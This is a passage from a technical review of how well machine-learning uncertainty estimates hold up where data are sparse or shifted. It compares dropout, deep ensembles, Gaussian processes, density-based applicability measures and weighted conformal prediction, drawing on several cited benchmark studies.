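Researchers who generate their own data know the true outcome at every input, including those left out of the training set, so they can compare uncertainty, density and error at the same points. This is rarely possible with real data. Park and Blei knew the true function in their toy test but compared uncertainty only with density.

### A hole in the training data

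Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. Their one-dimensional function was

$$f(x)=\sin(4x)+r_0+r_1x+\big(r_2+\tfrac12\big)x^2,$$

where $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, and the training data had a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. The three researchers tried 15, 50 and 150 training points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated the 50-point test with a standard deviation of 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and switched off 15% of them at random for each prediction.

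All three methods became more accurate with more data. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, and were sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. Extra noise in the outcomes widened them by a similar amount everywhere.

In the two-dimensional test, the true surface had ripples inside a central circle, and all the training points came from outside it. The Gaussian process had 500 training points and the dropout network had 10,000, because those numbers gave a similar fit to the training data. The Gaussian process's variance was low near the data and higher inside the circle. The dropout variance was about the same everywhere, although the network's errors inside the circle were large, so checking the variance against training data density would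 have detected the failure.

The test is weaker evidence of whether the Gaussian process was right. The ripples appear nowhere in the training data, so no method could have learned them, and the process's length scale had to be estimated from the surface outside the circle. The variance rose in the right place, but Djupskås and colleagues report no coverage for the hole, so the rise could have been much too small.

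They also retrained the one-dimensional dropout network with different random starting weights. Over 100 runs, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so the starting weights mattered a lot. The variance was flat in each of the four runs they examined closely. But the runs' predictions differed most where data were scarce, so pooling them gave intervals that widened in the gap. The pooled intervals looked even more like the Bayesian ones when the networks were trained without dropout. The pooled networks are essentially a deep ensemble.

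The networks were small and the dropout rate was fixed, so the study doesn't show that dropout uncertainty is always flat. Kendall and Gal's dropout network had higher epistemic variance on unfamiliar indoor scenes.

### Turbulence and distance from the data

Fluid simulations often use an approximate formula, called a turbulence closure, for the effects of turbulence that take too much computation to calculate directly. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce a published closure, so they could calculate the correct output for any input. The two inputs measure how fast the fluid is deforming and rotating, and the three outputs are coefficients between −1 and 1. The data have no noise, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

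The closure involves solving a cubic equation, and the sign of a quantity $D$ determines the form of the solution. Grogan and colleagues first trained on the whole input range, using 80,000 points. They then trained only on inputs with $D\ge0$, and finally only on inputs with $D\le0$. The test set was a grid of 490,000 points over the whole range.

They tested a deep ensemble of 40 small networks, a dropout network, a network trained by variational inference (which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights), and exact and approximate Gaussian processes. In the table, the miscalibration area is the average gap between nominal and observed frequencies. A value of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is about the worst possible.

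| Method | Error, trained on whole range | Error, trained on $D\ge0$ | Miscalibration area | Error, trained on $D\le0$ | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.0005 | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0008 | 0.043 | 0.485 | 0.059 | 0.439 |
| Variational inference | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.289 |
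| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.0017 | 0.021 | 0.285 | 0.059 | 0.139 |

Every method's root-mean-square error rose at least tenfold when part of the range was missing from training. For the models trained on $D\ge0$, uncertainty rose in the missing region under every method and broadly followed the error, so a density check would have given the right answer.

For the models trained on $D\le0$, the largest errors of the deep ensemble, the variational network and the approximate Gaussian process were near (−0.5, 0.5) on logarithmic axes, which isn't the point furthest from the training data. Yet the uncertainty of every method except the deep ensemble simply grew with distance from the training data. The deep ensemble's uncertainty followed the pattern of the errors better, although it was too low at the border of the training region.

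The shape of the closure probably explains the difference. Its coefficients change mostly while the inputs are between 0 and 10, and they are close to zero far beyond that range. The largest errors are at inputs of about 0.3 and 3, where the coefficients still change a lot. Further away, a model can be fairly accurate by predicting values near zero. The variance formula of a Gaussian process can't reflect this because it doesn't include the outcomes. The disagreement between networks in an ensemble can reflect it, because each network extrapolates from the outcomes it has fitted.

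A count of nearby training points would be zero throughout most of the missing region, so it couldn't rank the points there. A smooth density estimate could rank them, but it would fall with distance from the training data, which would put the highest expected uncertainty in the wrong place.

The numbers in the table are harder to interpret than the maps. They cover the whole grid, so they mix the training region with the missing one. The exact Gaussian process may therefore be poorly calibrated partly because its intervals were too wide where it was very accurate. The variational network had the lowest error of the neural networks on one split and the highest on the other, which Grogan and colleagues attribute to its random starting point. The deep ensemble's published average standard deviation after training on $D\le0$ is only 0.0005, while its mean absolute error is 0.019. If both are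 in the same units, the likelihood should be far worse than the published one, so it is unclear how overconfident the ensemble was.

The study is also a weak test of dropout, because the stated dropout rate is 0.1% and each network has 40 hidden units. At that rate, dropout would switch off no hidden units in about 96% of predictions, so the spread would be close to zero whatever the training data.

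### Systematic error in a deep ensemble

Jiménez and colleagues also know the distribution of the inputs in their synthetic example, where a deep ensemble mistook a systematic error for noise. The outcomes follow

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=x^4,$$

and the inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and puts most of its probability near 1. Below 0.4, the curve goes through about seven and a half waves with almost no noise. Above 0.4, it is smooth, but the outcomes are noisy.

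The input distribution gives the density exactly. About 18% of the training points fall below 0.4, and the density at 0.1 is less than a quarter of the density at 0.9. A density map would therefore correctly suggest more epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the deep ensemble's estimate was low.

But density is a poor guide to how difficult the left side is. Six of the waves lie between 0 and 0.1, where a training set of 100 has only about three points on average, and even a training set of 500 has only about 15. The density there isn't much lower than at 0.3, where the curve is far easier to follow.

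To measure how much predictions vary between training runs, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each, with different starting weights. They call the spread of these 200 networks' predictions the reference distribution. It includes variation from both the data and the starting weights, whereas a deep ensemble includes only variation from the starting weights. With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was 0.007, about a sixth of the reference value of 0.041. With 500 points, it was 0.004, compared with 0.013.

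They also measured bias, the average gap between the predictions and the true curve over repeated training sets. They report epistemic uncertainty as a variance, so the table below uses its square root, which is in the same units as bias.

| Method | Epistemic SD, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Epistemic SD, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
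| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Evidential regression | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

For the first five methods, the bias is larger than the reported epistemic uncertainty at both sample sizes. With five times as much data, the deep ensemble's uncertainty fell but remained well below the bias. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation (which fits a Gaussian to the weights around the best solution) instead gave several times more uncertainty than the reference distribution. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function.

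Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic uncertainty estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This is sensible for a deep ensemble, but the last two rows of the table suggest it doesn't hold for every method.

Building a reference distribution from real data requires a very large dataset. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each part to predict the logarithm of trip duration. The average variance between the 500 networks was 0.0129. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, close to the 0.0096 from the starting weights alone. This comparison can detect missing variance in real applications, but measuring bias requires the true function.

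The synthetic example can't separate the effects of density and difficulty, because the hard part of the curve also has fewer training points. Moving most of the points to the left would show how much of the error came from each.

### The area of applicability

Ecologists often map a species or soil property across a whole continent from a small number of field sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the parts of such a map where a model's test results should still apply. Those results usually come from cross-validation, which divides the training sites into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. The method has four steps:

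1. Rescale each predictor, such as summer temperature, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
2. For each new location $x$, calculate the dissimilarity index, which is the distance to the nearest training site $x_i$ in these rescaled predictors, divided by the average distance $\bar d$ between training sites:

$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{\min_i d(x,x_i)}{\bar d}.$$

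3. Calculate the same index for every training site, using only neighbours from other folds.
4. Take the largest of these training values as the threshold, after removing outliers (values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile).

The area of applicability covers everywhere the index is no higher than the threshold. Cross-validation has tested the model at such distances, so the average cross-validation error should apply there.

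Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks. They used real climate maps of Europe as predictors and calculated an artificial outcome from six of them, so they knew the true value at every location. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 25 to 100 randomly chosen sites. The true error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validated error on average, while the error outside was much larger.

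The index was less useful for ranking locations within the area. Meyer and Pebesma used cross-validated errors to convert the index into an expected error for each location. Across the simulations, the average $R^2$ between expected and true errors was only 0.21.

In one simulation with 50 training sites, the error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside, and the cross-validated error was 0.08. The correlation between the index and the absolute error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread between the forest's 500 trees, a common uncertainty measure for this kind of model, had a very different pattern from the errors. Each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so its prediction stays constant beyond the range of the data, and the spread stops growing.

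The area of applicability also depends on how the folds are chosen. In another example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave a cross-validated error of 0.019 and a small area, because most held-out sites had near neighbours in the training set. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each cross-validated error was roughly right for its own area.

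### Counting similar training sites

The dissimilarity index depends only on the nearest training site, so one isolated site counts as much as a dense group. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore proposed counting all the training sites within the threshold. With $\tau$ as the threshold, their local point density is

$$\mathrm{LPD}(x)=\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\!\left[\frac{d(x,x_i)}{\bar d}\le\tau\right].$$

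It is zero outside the area of applicability and at least one inside.

Schumacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated outcome across 82,405 map cells in Europe, with 19 climate variables as predictors. The training set was 100 randomly placed sites in one scenario and ten clusters of ten sites in the other, with each site within 100 kilometres of its cluster's central site. In both scenarios, they used a random forest and chose cross-validation folds so that the distances between training and test sites resembled the distances in the final map.

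To compare the dissimilarity index with local point density, they used cross-validated errors to predict the error from each measure. They then calculated how well the predictions matched the true root-mean-square error within narrow ranges of that measure.

| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True error, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True error, inside area of applicability | 0.044 | 0.078 |
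| Share of map inside the area | 90% | 96% |
| Match with true error ($R^2$), nearest-site distance | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Match with true error ($R^2$), local point density | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Typical gap between predicted and true error, nearest-site distance | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Typical gap between predicted and true error, local point density | 0.011 | 0.020 |

With random sites, the cross-validated error was only half the true error for the whole map. The excess came from the 10% of cells outside the area of applicability, where the error, inferred from the figures, was about 0.29. Inside the area, the true error was slightly below the cross-validated error. With clustered sites, cross-validation matched the true error for the whole map but overestimated it inside the area of applicability, where the estimate is supposed to apply.

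Density tracked the error better than nearest-site distance did in both scenarios. The difference was small for random sites, where the typical gap fell from 0.013 to 0.011, and larger for clustered ones. Where the distance-based prediction was furthest off, the local point density was usually low, so density adds information that distance doesn't provide. But in some parts of the clustered map, the density-based prediction was much too high.

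These $R^2$ values describe averages over many map cells, so they don't show how well density predicts the error in any one cell. They also come from one outcome function, with the same settings as the single simulation that Meyer and Pebesma examined closely. The dissimilarity index did well in that simulation but much less well on average over all 972 simulations, so local point density may also do less well on other functions. The outcome has no noise and depends only on the climate variables, so most errors come from missing data, which favours any measure of density.

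The counts are hard to compare between training sets. The average location had 31 similar sites in the clustered scenario and 18 in the random one, yet the true error inside the area was much higher with clustered sites. The threshold was nearly twice as high for the clustered sites (0.77 compared with 0.41) because the folds separated training and test sites by longer distances. Ten sites in one cluster also count as ten neighbours, even though their climates may be almost identical.

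Schumacher and colleagues did not compare density with the forest's own uncertainty, so their simulation tests whether density predicts error but not whether any reported uncertainty is right.

### The same measures on real data

Schumacher and colleagues also applied their method to plant species richness in South America, using 703 field sites. The random forest used four climate variables and elevation, and its cross-validated $R^2$ was 0.53. The dissimilarity index was highest in Patagonia and parts of the Andes and the west coast, and some of these places fell outside the area of applicability.

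The two measures disagreed most in the Amazon rainforest, especially in the west. Locations there had a close match among the training sites but few matches in total, so the density-based method predicted larger errors than the distance-based one. Nobody knows the true species richness of every map cell, so the case study can't show which prediction was better, but it does show where new field sites would be most useful for finding out.

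Other studies have directly tested the dissimilarity index against errors. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports that cross-validated performance matches true map accuracy better when the map includes only the area of applicability.

*Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade at ports from satellite images, found that the index was only weakly related to the error of individual predictions. Over 60 random splits of the US ports into halves, the rank correlation between the index and the error on held-out ports averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56 splits. The index therefore contains some information about error, but far less than in the closely examined simulation of Europe. The study also calculated the index for 35 Russian ports, and none exceeded the highest value among the US ports. This shows only that the Russian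 ports resemble the US ports in the chosen predictors.

### Failures of uncertainty and failures of density

The experiments with known errors show that either uncertainty or density can be wrong when the two disagree, and that both can be wrong when they agree.

| Experiment | Location of large errors | Did density or distance indicate them? | Did reported uncertainty indicate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
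| Dropout, two-dimensional hole | Inside the hole | Yes | No |
| Random forest, simulated map of Europe | Unfamiliar climates | Mostly | No |
| Deep ensemble, curve with many waves | Below 0.4 | Direction only | No |
| Gaussian processes, turbulence closure trained on $D\le0$ | Partway into the missing region | Wrong place within the region | Wrong place within the region |
| Deep ensemble, turbulence closure trained on $D\le0$ | Partway into the missing region | Wrong place within the region | Mostly |

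In the first three rows, the uncertainty method is at fault, and a density check would help to find the problem. A different method may fix it, as pooling several networks did for dropout. In the turbulence experiment, distance from the training data is a poor reference for judging uncertainty. The Gaussian processes would pass a density check and the deep ensemble would score worse, although the ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors better.

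Like density, the area of applicability depends on the choice of coordinates. Meyer and Pebesma (2020, preprint) point out that taking the logarithm of a predictor can greatly change the area, although the transformation does not affect a random forest's predictions.

Density may still be a reasonable guide to uncertainty where it doesn't match the actual error. In one of the preprint's examples, a random forest predicts beyond its data and the dissimilarity index rises, but the error doesn't rise in the same way. Meyer and Pebesma argue that uncertainty there should still be high because the model has no information about that region. Their argument is fair, since uncertainty describes the range of possible errors and a single function produces only one of them. By the same argument, a Gaussian process's high uncertainty isn't necessarily wrong where the turbulence closure happens to be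 almost flat.

Testing whether a model's uncertainty is the right size in a gap in the training data requires many functions. An experimenter can draw several hundred, train a model on each with the same gap, and count how often the model's 90% intervals contain the true value at a chosen point in the gap. If the model is a Gaussian process with the correct noise level and the functions are drawn from its prior, its intervals will have 90% coverage at that point on average. Functions from other sources would show how much that coverage depends on the assumed smoothness.

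## Image regression benchmarks with a shift between training and test

Researchers can also measure coverage under a shift in real images if they have true values for the shifted test set. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) measured it for ten uncertainty methods on eight image datasets. All ten methods had about 90% coverage when the test images resembled the training images, but fell well short of that on several of the shifted test sets. The study also tested whether feature density can identify the images on which a model's intervals fail.

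### The image tasks and their shifts

Each task is to predict one number from a 64 by 64 pixel image, after training on 6,592 to 20,614 examples. Two tasks use synthetic images, one to count the cells in a microscope picture and the other to estimate the angle of a chair.

For these two tasks, Gustafsson and colleagues created shifts by restricting the outcomes in the training set. In the tail version of the cell task, the training images show 51 to 150 cells and the test images show 1 to 200, so the model has to extrapolate in both directions. In the gap version, the training images show fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells, so the model has to interpolate. In the chair task, the angles run from 0 to 90 degrees. The training images cover 15 to 75 degrees in the tail version and leave out 30 to 60 in the gap version. An unrestricted version of each task serves as a baseline, which brings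 the total to twelve datasets.

Four of the other tasks are medical:

- **Heart volume:** estimate the volume of the left ventricle from an ultrasound frame. The training frames come from the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and the test frames from just before one, when it is large.
- **Skin lesions:** count the pixels that belong to a lesion. The training images come from Austria and the test images from Australia.
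- **Cell nuclei:** count the pixels that belong to nuclei in stained tissue. The training and test samples come from different institutions, which prepare and stain tissue differently.
- **Brain tumours:** count the tumour pixels in a slice of an MRI scan. The split between training and test scans is random, so the shift is small.

The last two tasks are estimating wealth from satellite images of African countries absent from training, and counting building pixels in aerial photographs. The building model trains on images of Austin and Chicago, and its test images show a rural part of Austria.

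### Coverage before and after the shift

Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. Plain conformal prediction gives every interval the same width. The Gaussian method trains a network to output a mean and a variance, and quantile regression trains one to output the two ends of the interval directly. The other two methods are ensembles of five networks each, one of ordinary networks and one of mean-and-variance networks.

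Gustafsson and colleagues then adjusted every method's intervals on validation images, which came from the same source as the training images. For each validation image, they calculated how far the true value lay outside the interval,

$$E_i=\max\big(l(x_i)-y_i,\;y_i-u(x_i)\big),$$

which is negative if the value lies inside. They took the 90% quantile $Q$ of these numbers and moved both ends of every interval outwards by $Q$ (inwards if $Q$ is negative). This gives 90% coverage on the validation images. The table shows the coverage of the same adjusted intervals on the test images, in per cent.

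| Test set | Conformal | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells, tails | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells, gap | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chairs, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chairs, tails | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Chairs, gap | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
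| Heart volume | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumours | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesions | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Cell nuclei | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Buildings | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Coverage outside the training range was much worse than these averages. About half of the images in the cell tail test have cell counts within the training range. If coverage was 90% for those, the Gaussian ensemble covered only about 27% of the others, and the ordinary ensemble about 10%. By the same calculation, the Gaussian ensemble covered about half of the images in the gap, so interpolation was less of a problem than extrapolation. Each time Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of the test images, coverage fell.

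No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. The two ensembles came closest on average, but the Gaussian ensemble had the lowest coverage on the cell nuclei, where plain conformal prediction did best. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this reversal. The constant width of the conformal intervals may have helped, because it cannot shrink on unfamiliar images.

### Why the conformal guarantee did not hold

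The adjustment on validation images is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees 90% coverage if the validation and test images are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A test image's $E$ is then equally likely to take any rank among the validation values, so it has about a 90% chance of being no larger than $Q$. This argument fails under a shift because $Q$ is still computed from errors on the old kind of image, so the intervals will be too narrow if the errors grow.

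*SteelAgent* (2026), a recent example from outside imaging, used the same kind of adjustment to predict the tensile strength of steel and tested the intervals on several kinds of held-out data. Coverage ranged from 91.0% down to 37.6%, with the lowest figure for a data source absent from training. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so it barely reflected the difference in coverage.

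### Rejecting images with low feature density

The other five methods use selective prediction, in which a model withholds its prediction when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues computed two density scores from the network's 512 features. One is the density under a mixture of four Gaussians, and the other is the average distance to the ten nearest training images. For comparison, they used the model's own variance as a third score. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the validation images.

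The table shows the results for the Gaussian method with the mixture score. The last column is an approximate calculation from the other three.

| Test set | Coverage, all images | Share answered | Coverage, answered images | Coverage, rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 54% | 89% | 14% |
| Cells, gap | 66% | 49% | 89% | 44% |
| Chairs, tails | 62% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| Chairs, gap | 69% | 65% | 91% | 29% |
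| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 91% | 60% | 52% |
| Buildings | 70% | 65% | 77% | 57% |

On the synthetic images, rejecting inputs by density worked almost perfectly. In the cell tail test, it rejected 46% of the images, close to the half that lie outside the training range, and coverage returned to 89%. The intervals did not change, so the gain came entirely from the rejections.

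The model's own variance was a much poorer guide. In the cell gap test, the variance threshold rejected only 2.5% of the images, though it was set to reject 5% of validation images, and coverage stayed at about 65%. A density check would have correctly shown that this variance was too low in the gap.

On the heart images, the mixture score rejected 29%, far more than 5%, so it detected that the images had changed. But coverage was about 68% on the rejected images, not much lower than the 75% on the answered ones. With the Gaussian ensemble, the mixture score rejected 35% of the heart images and coverage stayed at 80%.

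Rejecting images by density can even reduce coverage. The nearest-neighbour score rejected 16% of the building images, and coverage on the rest fell from 70% to 65%. The model's intervals must therefore have contained the true value for about 95% of the rejected images, even though those images were unlike the training images.

### Why density worked only on the synthetic images

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that simple density models may not be good enough for real images, but leave the question open. They tried two and eight Gaussians instead of four, five and 20 neighbours instead of ten, another distance measure, and a training constraint meant to make features preserve distances. None of these changes helped consistently. They did not try features from a different kind of network, so the features they used may have left out whatever made the real images difficult.

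Another explanation is that the relation between image and outcome changed. The number of cells in a synthetic picture is mostly visible, so an unfamiliar number produces an unfamiliar image. But a single ultrasound frame shows a flat slice of the heart, which doesn't fully determine the heart's volume.

Suppose hearts with volumes of 50 and 80 millilitres are equally likely to produce a certain kind of frame. If 50 is four times as common as 80 in the training set, the best estimate for such a frame is 56 millilitres. If the proportions are reversed in the test set, the best estimate there is 74. The frame is equally common in both sets, so even a perfect density model could not reveal the change.

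Nobody has shown that this happened with the heart images. One could test for it by finding pairs of training and test frames with nearly identical features and comparing their true volumes. A consistent difference would suggest that the relation between features and volume changed, or that the features leave something out.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) studies a clearer case, in which a model estimates carbon monoxide levels from a cheap air sensor. Lawal and colleagues trained on measurements from before December 2004 and tested on the following winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter measurements were outside the training range. Yet a Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. They attribute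 the change to winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor. The winter inputs may still have been unusual in combination, which checking each input's range separately cannot detect.

A third explanation is that unfamiliar images are not always difficult, as in the building test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) gives an example with a one-input classifier. A classifier trained on data close to the boundary between two classes will also do well far from the boundary, where it has no data, but one trained only on data at the extremes will do badly in the middle.

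### Reweighting the calibration data

Conformal prediction can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the two conditions for this, which come from a 2019 theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues. The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, in which case the change is called a covariate shift, and the new inputs must come from regions that the calibration data also cover. The weight of an input is the ratio of its densities,

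$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} .$$

For a new input $x$, the method chooses the smallest $Q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[E_i\le Q]}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\ge 0.9 .$$

If the new input's own weight is more than a tenth of the denominator, no finite $Q$ is large enough, so the interval is infinite. This amounts to withholding the prediction.

Suppose the car's developers have 1,000 calibration images, ten of them taken at night, and 30% of the images in use are night images. Each night image then has a weight of 30 and each daytime image about 0.7. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, is only about 105. With 100 calibration images, including one night image, a new night image would have 23% of the total weight, and its interval would be infinite. With no night images at all, the density ratio has no upper limit, and the method provides no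 information about uncertainty at night.

A density ratio has the advantage that it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh pointed out. But it is hard to estimate for images. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating it directly. They learn a threshold function $h(x)$ and penalize a scaled version of it for differing from the ratio. The squared difference is

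$$\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[(h-w)^2\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[h^2]-2\,\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[h]+\text{constant},$$

and both terms that depend on $h$ are simple averages over unlabelled inputs. Joshi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, but their regression test used a table of crime statistics and their image test was classification.

The weights can also make the guarantee less precise. The usual guarantee is an average over many calibration sets, so *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies coverage for the particular set a user has. In one example, the weight is about 21 in one region and close to 1 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest weight then treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

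None of this helps if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) includes a diagnostic for the assumption that it has not. Any such check needs some outcomes from the new conditions, because new inputs alone do not show whether the relation still holds.

The tail and gap tests violate the other condition. In both, Gustafsson and colleagues selected images by outcome. This produces target shift, in which the outcomes change in frequency but images with a given outcome look the same as before. Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, developed a conformal method for this case that weights examples by outcome, with $w(y)=q(y)/p(y)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new frequencies. They estimate the weights without any new outcomes, by finding those that make the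 reweighted old inputs match the new ones. But $p(y)$ is zero for a cell count that never occurs in training, so the method has no old examples to reweight in the tails or the gap.

### A prior that depends on the new input

In an ordinary Bayesian network, a new input does not affect the distribution over the network's weights. Slavutsky and Blei change this by making the prior depend on the new input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs:

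$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\propto\exp\int\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big]dy .$$

They motivate it with a model with two inputs, one of which never varies in training. The data then can't separate that input's effect from the intercept, so the model should become less certain when the input takes a new value. However, an exact Bayesian linear model with an ordinary prior already does this, because the prior leaves the effect uncertain.

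It is also unclear whether the new prior raises uncertainty for regression. The method computes the integral with a Gaussian of variance 1 over a fixed range of outcomes. If the prediction is linear in $\theta$, the term for $x^*$ has the same effect as an extra observation at $x^*$ with an outcome in the middle of the range. In an exact calculation, an extra observation lowers the uncertainty at $x^*$, so any increase would have to come from other parts of the method, such as its training procedure.

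That procedure draws many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance, and looks for a solution that works about equally well on all of them. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one sample will probably resemble the new data. The proof assumes that the new inputs fall in regions the training set covers, so resampling daytime images would not help with images taken at night.

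In a synthetic test, the outcome was a linear function of the input plus noise that grew with the input. The training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. The method had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, while Park and Blei's density uncertainty layers had an error of 0.081 and overstated the uncertainty. But the inputs furthest from the training data were also the noisiest, so the test doesn't show whether the method responded to distance or extended the trend in the noise.

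The method also had the lowest error, or close to it, on three small tables of real data in which the training and test sets came mostly from different clusters. Slavutsky and Blei report no interval coverage for these datasets.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer methods have narrowed the gap where the training and test inputs overlap, but not where a model has to extrapolate. The best evidence is the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which uses seven tables of engineering data. Progress on images is harder to judge, because Slavutsky and Blei, Joshi and colleagues, and Yi and colleagues all tested their methods on other data. Bui and Liu tested Density-Regression on depth estimation, among other tasks, and describe its uncertainty under shift as competitive with that of other modern methods. Matching an ensemble would not be enough, because the ensembles fell far short on Gustafsson's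 images.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods under no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. Under the soft shift, the test data are mostly at one end of the range but still overlap the training data. Under the hard shift, five of the datasets require extrapolation, such as predicting a power plant's output on hotter days than any in training. In the other two, the air sensor and a set of jet engines with an unfamiliar fault, the test inputs overlap the training inputs, but the relation between inputs and output changes. The target coverage for the intervals was 95%.

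| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Reweighted conformal quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of those answered |

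Reweighting raised coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 91% under the soft shift. Its drawback was that it withheld more predictions when there was less data. It withheld at most 1% of predictions on the four largest datasets, but 54% on one small dataset and 76% on another. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could compare them, exact weights led to slightly more rejections than estimated ones, so the rejections came from small effective samples rather than poor estimates of the density ratio.

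Under the hard shift, the reweighted method withheld 85% of its predictions on average, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Withholding a prediction is safer than giving an interval that is too narrow, but an engineer still doesn't know how large the error might be. The few intervals the method did give could also be wrong. On a dataset of concrete strength, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

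Excluding the reweighted method, average coverage under the hard shift was 46% on the extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with a changed relation. Extrapolation was therefore the larger problem, even though input density can reveal it. Detecting extrapolation is not enough to ensure good coverage. The deep ensemble's interval widths ranked the errors fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but the intervals were much too narrow.

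Gaussian processes widened their intervals away from the data by an amount that depended on the kernel. On a dataset of ship engines, one kernel gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Choosing the kernels that did best on the old data gave 80% coverage on the ship engines and raised coverage from 8% to 48% on a dataset of buildings. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on the old data were almost unrelated to improvements under the hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

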